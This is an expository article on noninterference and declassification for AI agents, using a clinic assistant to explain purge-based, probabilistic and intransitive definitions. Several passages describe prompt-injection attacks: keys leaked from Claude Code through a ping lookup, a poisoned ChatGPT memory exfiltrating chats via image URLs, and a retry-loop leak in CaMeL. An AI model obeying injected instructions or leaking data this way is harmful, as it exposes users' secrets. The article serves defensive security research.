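# Noninterference for AI agents: sensitivity tiers, declassification and testing

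## What noninterference says, and how it applies to an agent

A computer system that handles both secret and public information satisfies noninterference if changing or removing the secrets would not affect anything an unauthorised observer receives. Goguen and Meseguer introduced the idea in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for machines shared by users with different clearances. Researchers have since applied it to AI agents. For example, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for every agent that can be written in a small programming language.

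An AI agent is a language model together with the program around it. The program assembles the text the model receives (its context window), may keep a memory between conversations, and carries out the tool calls the model writes, such as reading a file or sending a message. Data of different sensitivity mix at all of these points. A record fetched for a doctor and a question from a stranger can sit a few lines apart in one context, and the model processes both in a single stream of tokens (word fragments), as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. Memory carries the mixed data into later conversations, and tool calls carry it out of the system. For example, if the agent types a diagnosis into a web search, the company that runs the search engine receives it.

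Imagine a clinic that runs such an agent as its assistant. Data and people there fall into three tiers. Public covers the opening hours and anyone who contacts the clinic from outside; Staff covers the appointment book and the rota; Clinical covers patient records. Information may flow upwards, since nobody minds a doctor knowing the opening hours. The assistant reads patient records, because doctors ask it for summaries, and it also answers outside callers. Callers need one thing from above their tier, the time of an appointment, and for this the clinic has a redactor, a small program that may release appointment times and nothing else. (Security researchers call a flow policy intransitive if it permits a release only through a named component of this sort, and such policies need a definition of their own.)

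### Deleting the high users' actions

Goguen and Meseguer describe a system as a state machine with users, commands, states and outputs. One fixed rule determines how the state changes when a given user issues a given command, and another determines what each user sees in each state. A history of the machine is a sequence w of user-command pairs, and out_u(w) is what user u sees after the machine has processed w from its initial state.

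Next comes the operation that later authors call the purge. For a group of users G, let P_G(w) be what remains of w after one deletes every pair whose user belongs to G. The group G does not interfere with another group G′ if

out_u(w) = out_u(P_G(w)), for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

The left side is what u actually sees, and the right side is what u would have seen if nobody in G had ever used the machine. When security levels are ordered, Goguen and Meseguer require that, for each pair of levels, users at or above the higher level must not interfere with users at or below the lower one.

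Four actions at the clinic are enough to see the equation at work:

1. A caller requests a visit.
2. The receptionist books Tuesday at 10:00.
3. The doctor records a diagnosis of diabetes.
4. The caller asks what to bring.

The caller's tier is Public, so the receptionist and the doctor are both high users relative to the caller, and the purge leaves only actions 1 and 4. Suppose the assistant replies "your insurance card" both after all four actions and after just those two. The equation then holds for this sequence. If it instead replies "your insurance card, and please come fasting" after all four, the two sides of the equation differ, and the assistant has violated noninterference even though it never told the caller the word "diabetes". High and low depend on the observer. For the receptionist, at the Staff tier, the purge deletes only the doctor's entry, so the booking may affect what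 she sees.

The definition is so strict that it forbids even replies the clinic wants to give. If the caller had asked "when is my visit?", the reply "Tuesday at 10:00" would also break the equation, because the purge removed the booking. The redactor exists to make that reply possible. Information-flow research calls a deliberate release like this declassification. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes declassification as a way to make the necessary exceptions to noninterference explicit and auditable.

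Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates the definition in cleaner notation and treats the last action in a sequence as an experiment. The observer performs the action, looks at the result and tries to infer what other people did beforehand. If no experiment can distinguish the full history from the purged one, the system is secure. Because the equation must hold for all sequences, one failed test refutes it, but passing tests cannot prove it. A proof usually relies on the "unwinding theorem", which replaces the claim about whole histories with three conditions on single steps. First, states that look alike to an observer must give that observer the same output. Second, they must still look alike after the same action. Third, an action by someone who may not interfere with the observer must leave the observer's view of the state unchanged.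 If all three conditions hold, induction on the length of the sequence shows that the system is secure.

What noninterference guarantees depends on what counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output rule captures everything the system gives to a user, and they leave aside whatever users learn outside it. If the assistant takes four seconds longer to answer questions about patients with long files, the caller can learn something from the delay, and the equation covers this leak only if the output includes the time of the reply. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, similarly hold that a system protects confidential information only with respect to a model of what attackers can observe. They list timing, whether a program terminates, and the exhaustion of shared memory or disk space among the channels that an incomplete model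 omits.

### Two runs

The 1982 equation compares a real history with a shortened one. Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues (2018), in *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference*, give an equivalent form that compares any two histories. Purge both of them for user u; if the results are identical, then u must see the same thing after either:

if P_G(w) = P_G(w′), then out_u(w) = out_u(w′).

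The two conditions are equivalent. If the original equation holds, u sees the same thing after w as after the purge of w, and likewise for w′, so two histories with the same purge look the same to u. Conversely, if the two-history condition holds, it applies to w and the purge of w, because purging a second time changes nothing and so both have the same purge. Therefore u sees the same thing after both, which is the original equation.

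In the clinic example, we can now keep the doctor's action but change its content, replacing "diabetes" with "sprained ankle" in action 3. We keep the other three actions the same and compare what the caller hears in each case.

This way of putting it also helps with a gap in the purge version. Most of a clinic's records were there before the assistant was. In the state machine they belong to the initial state, which the purge does not touch, so an assistant that read old diagnoses aloud to every caller could satisfy the equation: it would read them aloud on both sides. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the usual test for programs, which compares two executions that differ only in their confidential input, and the stored records can count as part of that input. For the assistant this means the same caller and the same questions with two different patient files behind them. (All this supposes a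 machine that always answers the same input in the same way. A language model usually draws its words at random, and the comparison then has to be between probabilities.)

An auditor cannot find a noninterference violation by reading one transcript. For example, a log might show the assistant telling a caller to come fasting. The doctor's note about diabetes may have caused the advice, or the assistant may give it to everybody. The log would be the same in both cases, and only a second run with a different note could distinguish them. A log that looks clean doesn't rule out a violation either. "I can't discuss that" reveals that a patient has a psychiatric file if the assistant says it only to patients who have one. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a two-line program with the same fault. It sets a public variable to 1 if a secret number is odd and does nothing if the number is even, so an observer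 who sees the variable unchanged learns that the number is even. They call this an implicit flow because the secret is never copied but still affects what the program does.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes trace properties from hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of permitted runs, so one can judge each run alone. An example is "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file." A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where each system is the set of all its runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty rather than a trace property because whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system has. In a deterministic system, two finite runs are enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any property that two finite runs can refute reduces to an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running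 side by side. Testers use the same approach when they run an agent twice with different secrets.

For a small machine, exhaustive checking is better than testing. Eggert and colleagues show that a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a finite-state system satisfies the purge definition. But an agent's state includes its entire context window, and even a modest context can hold more different texts than any program could go through. Exhaustive checking is therefore practical for the program around the model, or for an abstract description of it, but hardly for the model itself.

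### Why permission to read is not enough

Most systems protect data with access control, which determines who may open a file. In Clarkson and Schneider's terms this is a trace property, because a run can be checked by comparing each operation with the rights of whoever requested it. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that this check restricts the release of data but not what the reader does with it afterwards. Preventing leaks through access control would mean granting access only to programs that already obey a flow policy, and an access-control list gives no way to identify them.

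The clinic's assistant is allowed to open patient records because it needs them to write the doctors' summaries. Once it has opened a record, access control does not protect the information in it unless someone also restricts what the assistant may send, and a blanket restriction on sending would stop it from answering callers.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A code file contained a hidden instruction to read secret keys from a configuration file and then run `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer responds. `ping` first looks up the other computer's name on the network, and the attacker had arranged for that name to contain the keys, so the lookup would leak them. Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but by mistake it did not require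 approval for `ping`. A shorter list of permitted commands would have stopped this particular attack, so the paper counts it as a failure of least privilege (the rule that a component gets only the permissions it needs) as well as of information flow. But such lists cover commands one at a time, and this attack worked by passing data from one permitted step to the next.

A system can track data across steps by attaching a label to each piece and passing the label on to whatever it computes from that piece. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, published six years before Goguen and Meseguer's paper, arranges these labels in a lattice of security classes. An ordering determines which class may flow to which, and any two classes have a join, the lowest class at or above both. Data computed from two sources take the join of their labels. The clinic's tiers form a ladder, so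 the join is whichever tier is higher. If the clinic added a Billing tier, neither above nor below Clinical, a letter that drew on an invoice and a diagnosis would need a label above both. Goguen and Meseguer extend their definition to such compartments by replacing "x is higher than x′" with "x is not at or below x′".

Labels are a mechanism, and a system can satisfy noninterference without them. Rushby considers this independence an advantage of the definition, because a policy written as a set of access rules gives no guidance where the rules prove inadequate, and it is easy to build systems that follow the letter of the rules and are plainly insecure. Labels are also imprecise when applied to a language model. Nobody can yet say reliably which parts of a context influenced which parts of an answer, so a cautious system gives the answer the combined label of everything in the context.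 *SPA* (2026) describes an agent system called FIDES that keeps one label for the whole context of its planning model, joined from the labels of all the information the model has seen, and checks every tool call against it. With this approach, one patient record in the assistant's context would make every later reply Clinical data, even a reply that only gave the opening hours. Sabelfeld and Myers call the same problem in older systems label creep.

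### Untrusted content as the high input

Sabelfeld and Myers credit Biba with observing that integrity is the dual of confidentiality. Confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps it from flowing in from the wrong sources. Labels can record both, as in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), where labels track "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?".

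The same definition also covers integrity if the inputs and outputs are reassigned. Content that the agent's owner has no reason to trust, such as web pages and incoming email, replaces the high input, and consequential actions, such as sending a record or cancelling a visit, replace the low output. The agent has integrity in this sense if any two runs that differ only in the untrusted content lead to the same consequential actions.

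Prompt injection violates noninterference. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, and the model may obey it as if the user had given it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives a simple example in which a user tells an agent to summarise the inbox, and one of the emails contains an order to forward all files to the attacker. The user's command and the email enter the same context, which may also hold sensitive data from earlier work. At the clinic, the email might be a referral letter with a line in white type that tells the assistant to send the patient's file to an outside address. If the assistant sends the file when it is run on the letter with that line, but not when it is run on the letter without it, the untrusted text has interfered.

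In practice, one attack often violates both readings. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT application for macOS in which an instruction injected through a document or website was saved to the application's long-term memory. From then on, the application sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server inside the web address of an invisible image. Integrity failed when untrusted content reached a store that should hold only the user's preferences, which then caused repeated confidentiality failures.

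Developers train models to resist such instructions, with partial success. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that GPT-Red, an automated system OpenAI uses to find weaknesses in its own models, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. This is a reason to want a guarantee that holds even if the model obeys the attacker. Noninterference could provide one, but only against outside influence. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a system can also damage integrity without any outside interaction, by computing something wrongly. An assistant that cancels the wrong patient's visit through its own error may do so identically in both runs, without violating noninterference.

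Applied strictly, the integrity reading is as restrictive as the confidentiality reading. The clinic wants the assistant to book the visit requested in the referral letter, but the letter is untrusted. If the letter may not affect any consequential action, the assistant cannot book the visit. Some component or person has to accept the requested visit as genuine while giving the rest of the letter no authority. Information-flow researchers call this decision "endorsement", and it does for untrusted content what the redactor does for appointment times.

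## Stating the property tier by tier for an agent whose outputs are random

High and low depend on the observer, so the clinic has to check its assistant separately for each tier. For the observer at tier t, divide everything the assistant takes in, including stored records and memory, into inputs that may flow to t and inputs that may not. Per-tier noninterference requires that, for every tier t and any two inputs x and x′ that agree on everything that may flow to t,

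P(V_t = v | x) = P(V_t = v | x′), for every v.

V_t is everything the observer at tier t sees during the run. We ignore the redactor for now, so no information may flow to a lower tier.

"Per-tier noninterference", which is not a standard term, means the multilevel definition of noninterference applied to the probabilities of outputs instead of the outputs themselves. Rushby gives each user or component a clearance and lets one influence another only if the second's clearance is at or above the first's. He proves that every transitive policy (if A may influence B and B may influence C, then A may influence C) has this form, so checking tier by tier is enough for such policies. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the paper on the LLMbda calculus, makes the observer's level a parameter m of its definition and proves the property for every m.

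Three ordered tiers need two checks. The check for the Public observer varies the appointment book and the patient records together, and the check for the Staff observer varies only the patient records. The Clinical observer may see everything, so there is nothing to vary. Both checks are needed because the Staff check holds the appointment book fixed, so it cannot catch a booking that leaks to callers, and the Public check does not cover what the receptionist sees. In general, n ordered tiers need n − 1 checks. Goguen and Meseguer count by pairs of levels, which gives three conditions for the clinic. One of these is redundant, because if bookings and records together cannot affect what callers see, records alone cannot either.

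The number of checks grows faster with compartments. Suppose the clinic adds a Billing tier beside Clinical, with a combined tier above both. The doctor is no longer allowed to see everything, so Clinical now needs a check too, along with Public, Staff and Billing. With k independent compartments there are 2^k combinations and 2^k − 1 checks, so ten compartments need 1,023 checks. A clinic that wants to keep each patient's records from the other patients needs a compartment for every patient. That is too many observers to test one by one, but one proof can cover them all.

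### Secrets that leak only in combination

Suppose the assistant tells a caller to come fasting only if the patient's file records diabetes and the appointment book shows a morning visit. Callers are not allowed to learn either fact. A tester starts with a patient who has no diabetes and an afternoon visit. Changing only the diagnosis leaves the reply the same, and so does changing only the visit time. Both secrets look safe, but a caller who is told to come fasting learns both. The tests miss this leak because each one changes one condition while the other is still false.

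The definition catches this leak because it covers any two inputs that agree on what the observer may learn, including two that differ in several secrets at once. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking an agent's tool calls just before they run, states the requirement as a maximum over all contexts and, within each context, all pairs of values for the secret. The maximum over contexts matters here because one secret's context includes the other secrets.

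Changing one secret at a time works if the tester does it for every combination of values the other secrets can take. A series of single changes can turn any combination into any other, so if no single change alters the output distribution, changing several secrets at once doesn't either. But twenty yes-or-no secrets have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a tester who changes one secret at a time from a single starting combination checks only 21 of them.

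### Nearly equal distributions

A language model can word its reply differently on identical inputs, so two runs with different low outputs may not indicate a violation. Li and colleagues note that the property compares distributions of runs, so a finite sample does not conclusively show a violation, nor does it establish the property if no differences appear.

Exact equality is also too strict for most useful systems. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) gives the example of a password checker, which violates noninterference by telling people whether their guess was right, and argues for a bound on how much the system leaks. Exact equality is also hard for an agent to meet because a model's word probabilities depend on its whole context, so a patient record anywhere in that context may slightly shift the wording of an unrelated reply.

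The usual way to measure how far apart two distributions are is total variation distance. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) gives the formula for distributions P and Q over a finite set of outputs:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over all outputs y.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no output in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of outputs, which is how *A Rate-Distortion Based Secrecy System with Side Information at the Decoders* (2014) defines it. An agent satisfies approximate per-tier noninterference with tolerance δ if the distance between the two distributions of V_t is at most δ for every tier t and every permitted pair x and x′.

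This distance determines how well an observer can guess. Suppose the secret is equally likely to be either of two values, and the observer sees one output. The best strategy is to guess whichever value makes that output more probable, and it succeeds with probability ½ Σ max(P(y), Q(y)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, so this comes to

½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

Suppose callers ask what to bring, and the assistant replies "just your insurance card" with probability 0.60 if the patient has no diabetes and 0.50 if the patient has it. The caller notes only whether the assistant gave that reply. The distance is ½ (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, and the caller's best guess is right 55% of the time.

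Published figures for "advantage" need careful reading because the term is calculated in two ways. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a set of security tests for agents, defines leakage advantage as the distance between the chance of a correct guess and one half, which is 0.05 in this example. For its measurements, it subtracts the rate of violations in harmless runs from the rate in attacked runs. The same kind of subtraction would give 0.10 here.

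Total variation also matters because it compares the probabilities of sets of outputs. Ahmadian and Torfah express probabilistic noninterference through the worst-case difference in output probabilities, which is zero for an exactly secure system, but comparing replies one by one can make a large leak look tiny. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies, all equally likely under one secret, while under the other secret only 500 of them occur, each twice as often. No reply's probability changes by more than 0.001, but the total variation distance is 0.5 and the best guess of the secret is right 75% of the time. Language models produce long texts, each of them very improbable, so this case is more typical than the insurance-card example.

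The 55% figure assumed even odds. If only one patient in ten has diabetes, a caller who always guesses "no diabetes" is right 90% of the time. A single reply cannot improve on that, because even when the insurance-card reply is absent, the probability of diabetes rises only from 10% to about 12%. The leak is therefore zero when measured by the increase in vulnerability, Ahmadian and Torfah's term for the observer's chance of guessing the secret. Total variation is 0.10 for any population. It is the safer measure for a guarantee, because some callers will already have narrowed the patient's condition down to two possibilities.

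### Repeated looks

A diagnosis usually stays the same from one call to the next, so a caller can repeat the question. Suppose the caller asks 100 times in independent sessions. The insurance-card reply comes about 60 times if the patient has no diabetes and about 50 times otherwise. The best rule is to guess "no diabetes" if the count is 56 or more and "diabetes" otherwise, which is right about 84% of the time.

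For small leaks, the number of looks needed grows as the inverse square of the distance. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.50, the caller would need about 10,000 looks to guess correctly 84% of the time. A claim that an agent leaks at most 0.01 per conversation therefore means little without a limit on conversations or on questions about the same patient.

The distance for a whole session, or for several sessions, is at most the sum of the distances for the individual steps. If we switch the steps from one secret to the other one at a time, each switch moves the distribution of the whole transcript by at most that step's distance, and the bound follows from the triangle inequality. Ten conversations at 0.01 each give a distance of at most 0.10, so the best guess of the secret is right at most 55% of the time. After 100 such conversations the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything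 out, although the true distance may be much lower.

The sum is valid only if each step's distance holds given everything the observer has already seen. Suppose the assistant opens each message with "Hello" or "Good morning" and closes it with "Bye" or "Kind regards", using each half the time whether or not the patient has a psychiatric file. The opening and closing always match in formality if the file exists and always differ if it doesn't. A tester who checks openings and closings separately finds a distance of zero for both, but anyone who sees a whole message can tell whether the file exists. The same can happen if the two lines go to people in different compartments who later share them, so combined tiers are worth checking even if no single person has clearance for both compartments.

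### What counts as visible

All these numbers depend on what V_t contains. Suppose the assistant always sends the same text when a caller asks for directions. If the patient's file lists a drug, however, the assistant first searches the web for the drug's side effects. Callers, the search company and anyone watching the clinic's network traffic are all Public observers.

| What counts as visible | File lists a drug | File lists no drug | Verdict |
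|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | Directions | Directions | Pass |
| Text and delay | Directions after 6 seconds | Directions after 2 seconds | Fail |
| Number of encrypted messages leaving the clinic | Two | One | Fail |
| Text of tool calls that leave the clinic | A query naming the drug | No query | Fail |

The agent behaves identically in all four rows. *Observer-Quotient Security* warns that a proof for a small class of observers may become false once one more side channel is admitted, as in the second row. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) works out the two extremes, in which an observer who cannot tell any outputs apart detects no leak and one who sees every output exactly detects the whole leak.

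Removing something from the observer's view can never increase the total variation distance, so an agent that passes with a wide view also passes with every narrower view contained in it. It therefore makes sense to start with the widest view a real observer could have and narrow it only for a stated reason.

Li and colleagues' definition covers the raw bytes of every outgoing event, in order, including the agent's final answer. Encoded, paraphrased or split-up secrets therefore count without a separate rule for recognising each disguise. Alpay and Alpay use a much narrower test in their experiments. They plant a marker string in data the caller has no right to and look for exactly that string in the output. Finding the marker proves a leak, but they acknowledge that its absence proves little because the model may paraphrase the secret or reveal something correlated with it.

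Timing needs a tolerance because clocks and networks are noisy. *Data-Driven Debugging for Functional Side Channels* (2018) calls a program ε-approximately noninterfering if, for any fixed public input, changing the secret changes the running time by at most ε. This ε is an amount of time, whereas δ is a difference in probability, so one can be small while the other is large. If replies take exactly 2.00 seconds with one secret and 2.05 with the other, the program passes with ε = 0.1 seconds, but the total variation distance between the two timing distributions is 1, so an observer with a precise enough clock can always tell the secrets apart. Random network delay would hide the difference in a single reply, but an observer could recover it by averaging over many replies.

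Refusals are outputs too, and a tester who excludes them before comparing answers can miss a leak. Suppose the assistant refuses 40% of requests about patients with a psychiatric file and none about other patients, and its remaining answers have the same distribution in both cases. Comparing only the answers shows no difference. With refusals included, the distance is 0.40, and a single output gives an observer a 70% chance of correctly guessing whether the patient has a psychiatric file.

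Kozyri, Schneider and colleagues (2019) observe in *Beyond Labels* that security labels which change while a program runs may themselves encode sensitive information. For example, if the system marks a reply Clinical only when the patient has a file, the receptionist can infer that the file exists when she sees the mark.

### Runs that never finish

An agent may also produce no answer because it loops, it crashes or a security check stops it. Termination-insensitive noninterference lets a secret affect whether the program finishes but nothing else. According to Garby and colleagues, almost all security guarantees are of this kind.

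The condition is hard to state for random outputs. Garby and colleagues first tried requiring equal probabilities among the runs that finish, but found that this definition was wrong. For example, an agent tosses a coin and answers "yes" on heads. On tails, it answers "no" if the secret is 0 and hangs if the secret is 1. The agent ought to pass, because the secret affects only whether it finishes. But the first definition would reject it, because "yes" makes up half the answers among finished runs when the secret is 0 and all of them when the secret is 1.

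Under their eventual definition, the two distributions are compatible if they could become equal had the unfinished runs finished in some suitable way. Formally, each secret gives every answer a probability, and these may add up to less than 1, with the remainder being the probability that the run never finishes. The two distributions are compatible if some third distribution, also with a total of at most 1, gives every answer at least as much probability as either of them. Such a distribution exists exactly when the sum, over all answers, of the larger of the two probabilities is at most 1. In the coin example the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the agent passes.

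The condition permits more than its name suggests. Consider an agent with these probabilities:

| | "Yes" | "No" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Secret is 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The larger values again add up to 1, so the agent satisfies the termination-insensitive definition. Yet an observer who sees one run can guess the secret correctly 65% of the time, even though the share of unfinished runs is the same in both rows. The definition allows this because both rows would have been half "yes" and half "no" if all the unfinished runs had answered "no" in the first row and "yes" in the second.

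Garby and colleagues prove a limit on such leaks. The distance between the finished outputs is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. Here the limit is 0.30, and the agent reaches it. If an agent always finishes, the limit is zero and the definition is the same as exact equality. In their calculus, however, a run that a policy check stops also counts as unfinished, so the more often a system blocks its agent, the more the remaining outputs can reveal without violating the termination-insensitive guarantee.

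A caller can often tell whether a run finished, because no answer comes if it didn't. This reveals at most one bit per run, but retries can reveal more. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks where its data came from. The interpreter ran inside an ordinary retry loop that did no tracking, so an attacker could make the interpreter test a secret, observe whether the policy check blocked the attempt, and try again with a different test. If the secret were a bank balance between 0 and 1,048,575, and each attempt tested whether the balance was above the middle of the remaining range, 20 attempts would reveal it exactly.

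## Policies that allow release only through a named component

The clinic wants callers to learn appointment times only through the redactor. A doctor sometimes books a follow-up visit while writing up a patient, so the time can come from the Clinical tier. The flow policy must therefore let Clinical influence the redactor (Clinical → redactor) and let the redactor influence Public (redactor → Public). Under the ordinary definition of noninterference, allowing Clinical → Public would also permit releases that bypass the redactor, while forbidding it would rule out releases through the redactor too.

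Suppose the clinic does not allow it, and consider three actions:

1. The doctor books a follow-up for Tuesday at 10:00.
2. The redactor releases the time of the next visit.
3. The caller asks when the visit is.

The purge deletes the doctor's booking, so the answer "Tuesday at 10:00" still violates noninterference, even though the redactor has released the time. Eggert and colleagues give the same three-step example with a single bit in place of the appointment. If the clinic does allow Clinical → Public, the purge keeps everything the doctor does, and the assistant may read diagnoses to callers without using the redactor.

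Rushby describes this dilemma for a device that encrypts network messages. The body of each message must go through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass that leaves it readable. A policy that forbids the plaintext side from influencing the network side would rule out all traffic, since all of it starts on the plaintext side, but a policy that allows this influence could let message bodies reach the network unencrypted.

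The ordinary definition can handle a release if the intermediary is a person. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (Zhang, 2010) describes a machine in which one user switches a light that a second user sees, and the second user switches another light that a third user sees. The machine satisfies ordinary noninterference under a policy that permits no flow from the first user to the third, yet the second user can look at the first light and set the other to match. A receptionist who reads a time from her screen and types it to a caller does the same thing. Her typing is her own action, so the purge keeps it. The redactor is different because the system computes the redactor's message from the doctor's entry, which the purge has deleted.

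### Keeping the actions that the redactor could pass on

Goguen and Meseguer proposed a treatment of such policies in 1982, but Rushby reports that it was incorrect and that they recognised this two years later. He credits the first satisfactory treatment to Haigh and Young's *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT* (1987). Haigh and Young delete a high user's action only if no intermediary acted afterwards and could have passed it on. Whether an action should be deleted therefore depends on what came after it.

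Rushby made this precise with a function called sources. Write aα for a history that begins with action a and continues with α, and dom(a) for the component that performed a. The set sources(α, u) contains the components that could still get information to u during α:

- For the empty history, sources(ε, u) = {u}.
- If dom(a) may influence some member of sources(α, u), then sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)}.
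- Otherwise, sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u).

The intransitive purge, ipurge, uses this set to decide which actions to keep:

- For the empty history, ipurge(ε, u) = ε.
- If dom(a) is in sources(aα, u), then ipurge(aα, u) = a · ipurge(α, u).
- Otherwise, ipurge(aα, u) = ipurge(α, u).

Eggert and colleagues call a system IP-secure if out_u(α) = out_u(ipurge(α, u)) for every history α and every observer u.

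By hand, it is easiest to start with the last action and work backwards. The set begins as {Public}, since the caller is the observer. Here is the history above, in which the redactor acts:

| Action, last first | Whom in the set may it influence? | Set afterwards | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller asks | Public | Public | Yes |
| Redactor releases the time | Public | Public, redactor | Yes |
| Doctor books the visit | Redactor | Public, redactor, Clinical | Yes |

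Nothing is deleted, so the caller may hear "Tuesday at 10:00". Without the redactor's action, the result changes:

| Action, last first | Whom in the set may it influence? | Set afterwards | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller asks | Public | Public | Yes |
| Doctor books the visit | Nobody | Public | No |

Now the caller must get the same answer as if the doctor had booked nothing. If the assistant says "Tuesday at 10:00", it has bypassed the redactor and violated the definition.

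If the doctor moves the visit from Tuesday to Wednesday after the redactor has released the time, ipurge keeps the original booking and deletes the change, so the caller must keep hearing "Tuesday" until the redactor acts again.

For a transitive policy, ipurge and the ordinary purge delete the same actions, so the new definition includes the old one as a special case. Like the old definition, it does not cover records that existed before the system started. One remedy is to count loading each record as a Clinical action at the start of the history.

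### Rushby's conditions on single steps

Rushby again gives three conditions on single steps that together prove a system secure. Write s ~u t if states s and t look alike to component u, and s·a for the state after action a. The first two conditions are the same as for ordinary noninterference, and the third is weaker than its ordinary counterpart:

- **Output consistency:** if s ~u t, then u sees the same output in both states.
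- **Local respect:** if dom(a) may not influence u, then s ~u s·a.
- **Weak step consistency:** if s ~u t and also s ~dom(a) t, then s·a ~u t·a. If two states look alike both to the observer and to whoever acts, they must still look alike to the observer after the action.

Ordinary step consistency applies whenever the two states look the same to the observer, even if they look different to the component that acts.

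Suppose two states differ only in the time of a visit, which the redactor can read and the caller cannot. When the redactor releases the time, the caller becomes able to tell the states apart. Weak step consistency allows this because the redactor could already tell them apart. If the caller asks a question instead, the caller is both observer and actor, so the states must still look the same to it afterwards. The caller therefore cannot extract the time just by asking. Now suppose the states differ only in a diagnosis, which the redactor cannot read either. Then even the redactor's action must leave the states looking the same to the caller.

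Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's theorem of this kind was wrong, and he machine-checked the proof of his replacement. His conditions are sufficient for IP-security but not necessary. Eggert and colleagues later found conditions that are both. For each observer u and each component v that may not influence u directly, the states before and after v acts must look alike to u. They must keep looking alike to u as long as only components that v may not influence take further steps. For example, the requirement no longer applies once the redactor acts after the doctor.

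### Learning an order that neither redactor knew

Van der Meyden argued in *What, Indeed, Is Intransitive Noninterference?* (2007) that Haigh and Young's definition accepts some systems it should reject. His example has two high users, each with a separate declassifier, and one low observer.

At the clinic, these could be a cardiology department and a psychiatry department, each with its own records and its own redactor. Neither redactor can see the other department's records. Let h1 and h2 be bookings by cardiology and psychiatry, and let d1 and d2 be the releases by their redactors. Compare two histories:

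- h1, h2, d1, d2
- h2, h1, d1, d2

After both releases, the assistant lists the visits for the caller in the order the departments booked them, because a shared table stores them in that order. The caller can then tell whether cardiology or psychiatry booked first, and might guess which department referred the patient to the other.

The system passes the ipurge test. Each booking comes before a release by that department's redactor, so ipurge keeps all four actions in both histories. The purged histories still differ, so the definition allows the caller to see different things. But neither redactor knew the order of the bookings, because the cardiology redactor could know only about h1 and the psychiatry redactor only about h2. They could not have worked out the order even by pooling what they knew, since they had no common clock. *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der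 Meyden, 2008) gives the general principle that whatever an agent knows about others should follow from the combined knowledge of the agents that can affect it.

His alternative, ta-security, starts from the most that each component may know. Write αa for a history that ends with action a. The function ta is then:

- For the empty history, ta_u(ε) = ε.
- If dom(a) may not influence u, then ta_u(αa) = ta_u(α).
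- Otherwise, ta_u(αa) = (ta_u(α), ta_dom(a)(α), a).

In the last case, u keeps what it already had and receives everything the acting component may know, plus the fact that the action took place. A system is ta-secure if any two histories with the same value of ta_u give u the same output.

In both clinic histories, the cardiology redactor has (ε, ε, h1) when it acts. The booking by psychiatry adds nothing to this, whether it comes first or second. The psychiatry redactor has (ε, ε, h2) when it acts. After both releases, the caller's value is therefore

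((ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1), (ε, ε, h2), d2)

in both histories. It contains the order of the two releases but not the order of the bookings. Since the values are equal, ta-security requires the caller to see the same thing in both cases, and the clinic's list fails.

Eggert and colleagues prove that ta-security is IP-security plus the condition that swapping two neighbouring actions makes no difference to an observer unless both may directly influence the observer or some component that acts in that part of the history. If one redactor served both departments, it could see both bookings, and the caller could then learn their order.

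Rushby's conditions fit ta-security better than the definition he designed them for. Van der Meyden showed that any system that meets the conditions is ta-secure. Conversely, every ta-secure system meets them if one adds a complete record of past actions to its state.

Even ta-security lets a declassifier release any information the policy allows it to receive, whether or not it has received it. Suppose the doctor records diabetes, the redactor releases only an appointment time, and the assistant then tells the caller the diagnosis on its own. Ta-security accepts this system because Clinical may influence the redactor, so the diagnosis counts as released. TO-security, a stricter definition, counts only what the declassifier has observed, so it would reject the system if the redactor had observed only the time.

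### The cost of checking

Eggert and colleagues worked out how hard it is to check each definition for a finite system with D components, A actions and S states:

| Definition | Growth of running time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary noninterference | D · A · S |
| IP-security | D² · A · S |
| ta-security | D³ · A · S |
| TO-security | No algorithm can decide every case |

The first three entries leave out a factor that is constant in practice. Before this work, the best known bound for IP-security was doubly exponential. With ten components, the bound for ta-security is only a hundred times the bound for the ordinary definition. If a system is insecure, the algorithms also return two histories that should look the same to some observer but don't.

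TO-security is undecidable, even for a particular policy with four components. No program can correctly determine whether every finite system is TO-secure under that policy, though one can still prove that a particular system is.

The main practical obstacle is the number of states, which can exceed a trillion in a system with 40 yes-or-no variables. For systems that are too large to search, or infinite, engineers can use the single-step conditions in a hand-guided proof. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2018) reports that several large projects have proved intransitive noninterference for separation kernels, which are small operating-system cores that keep programs apart.

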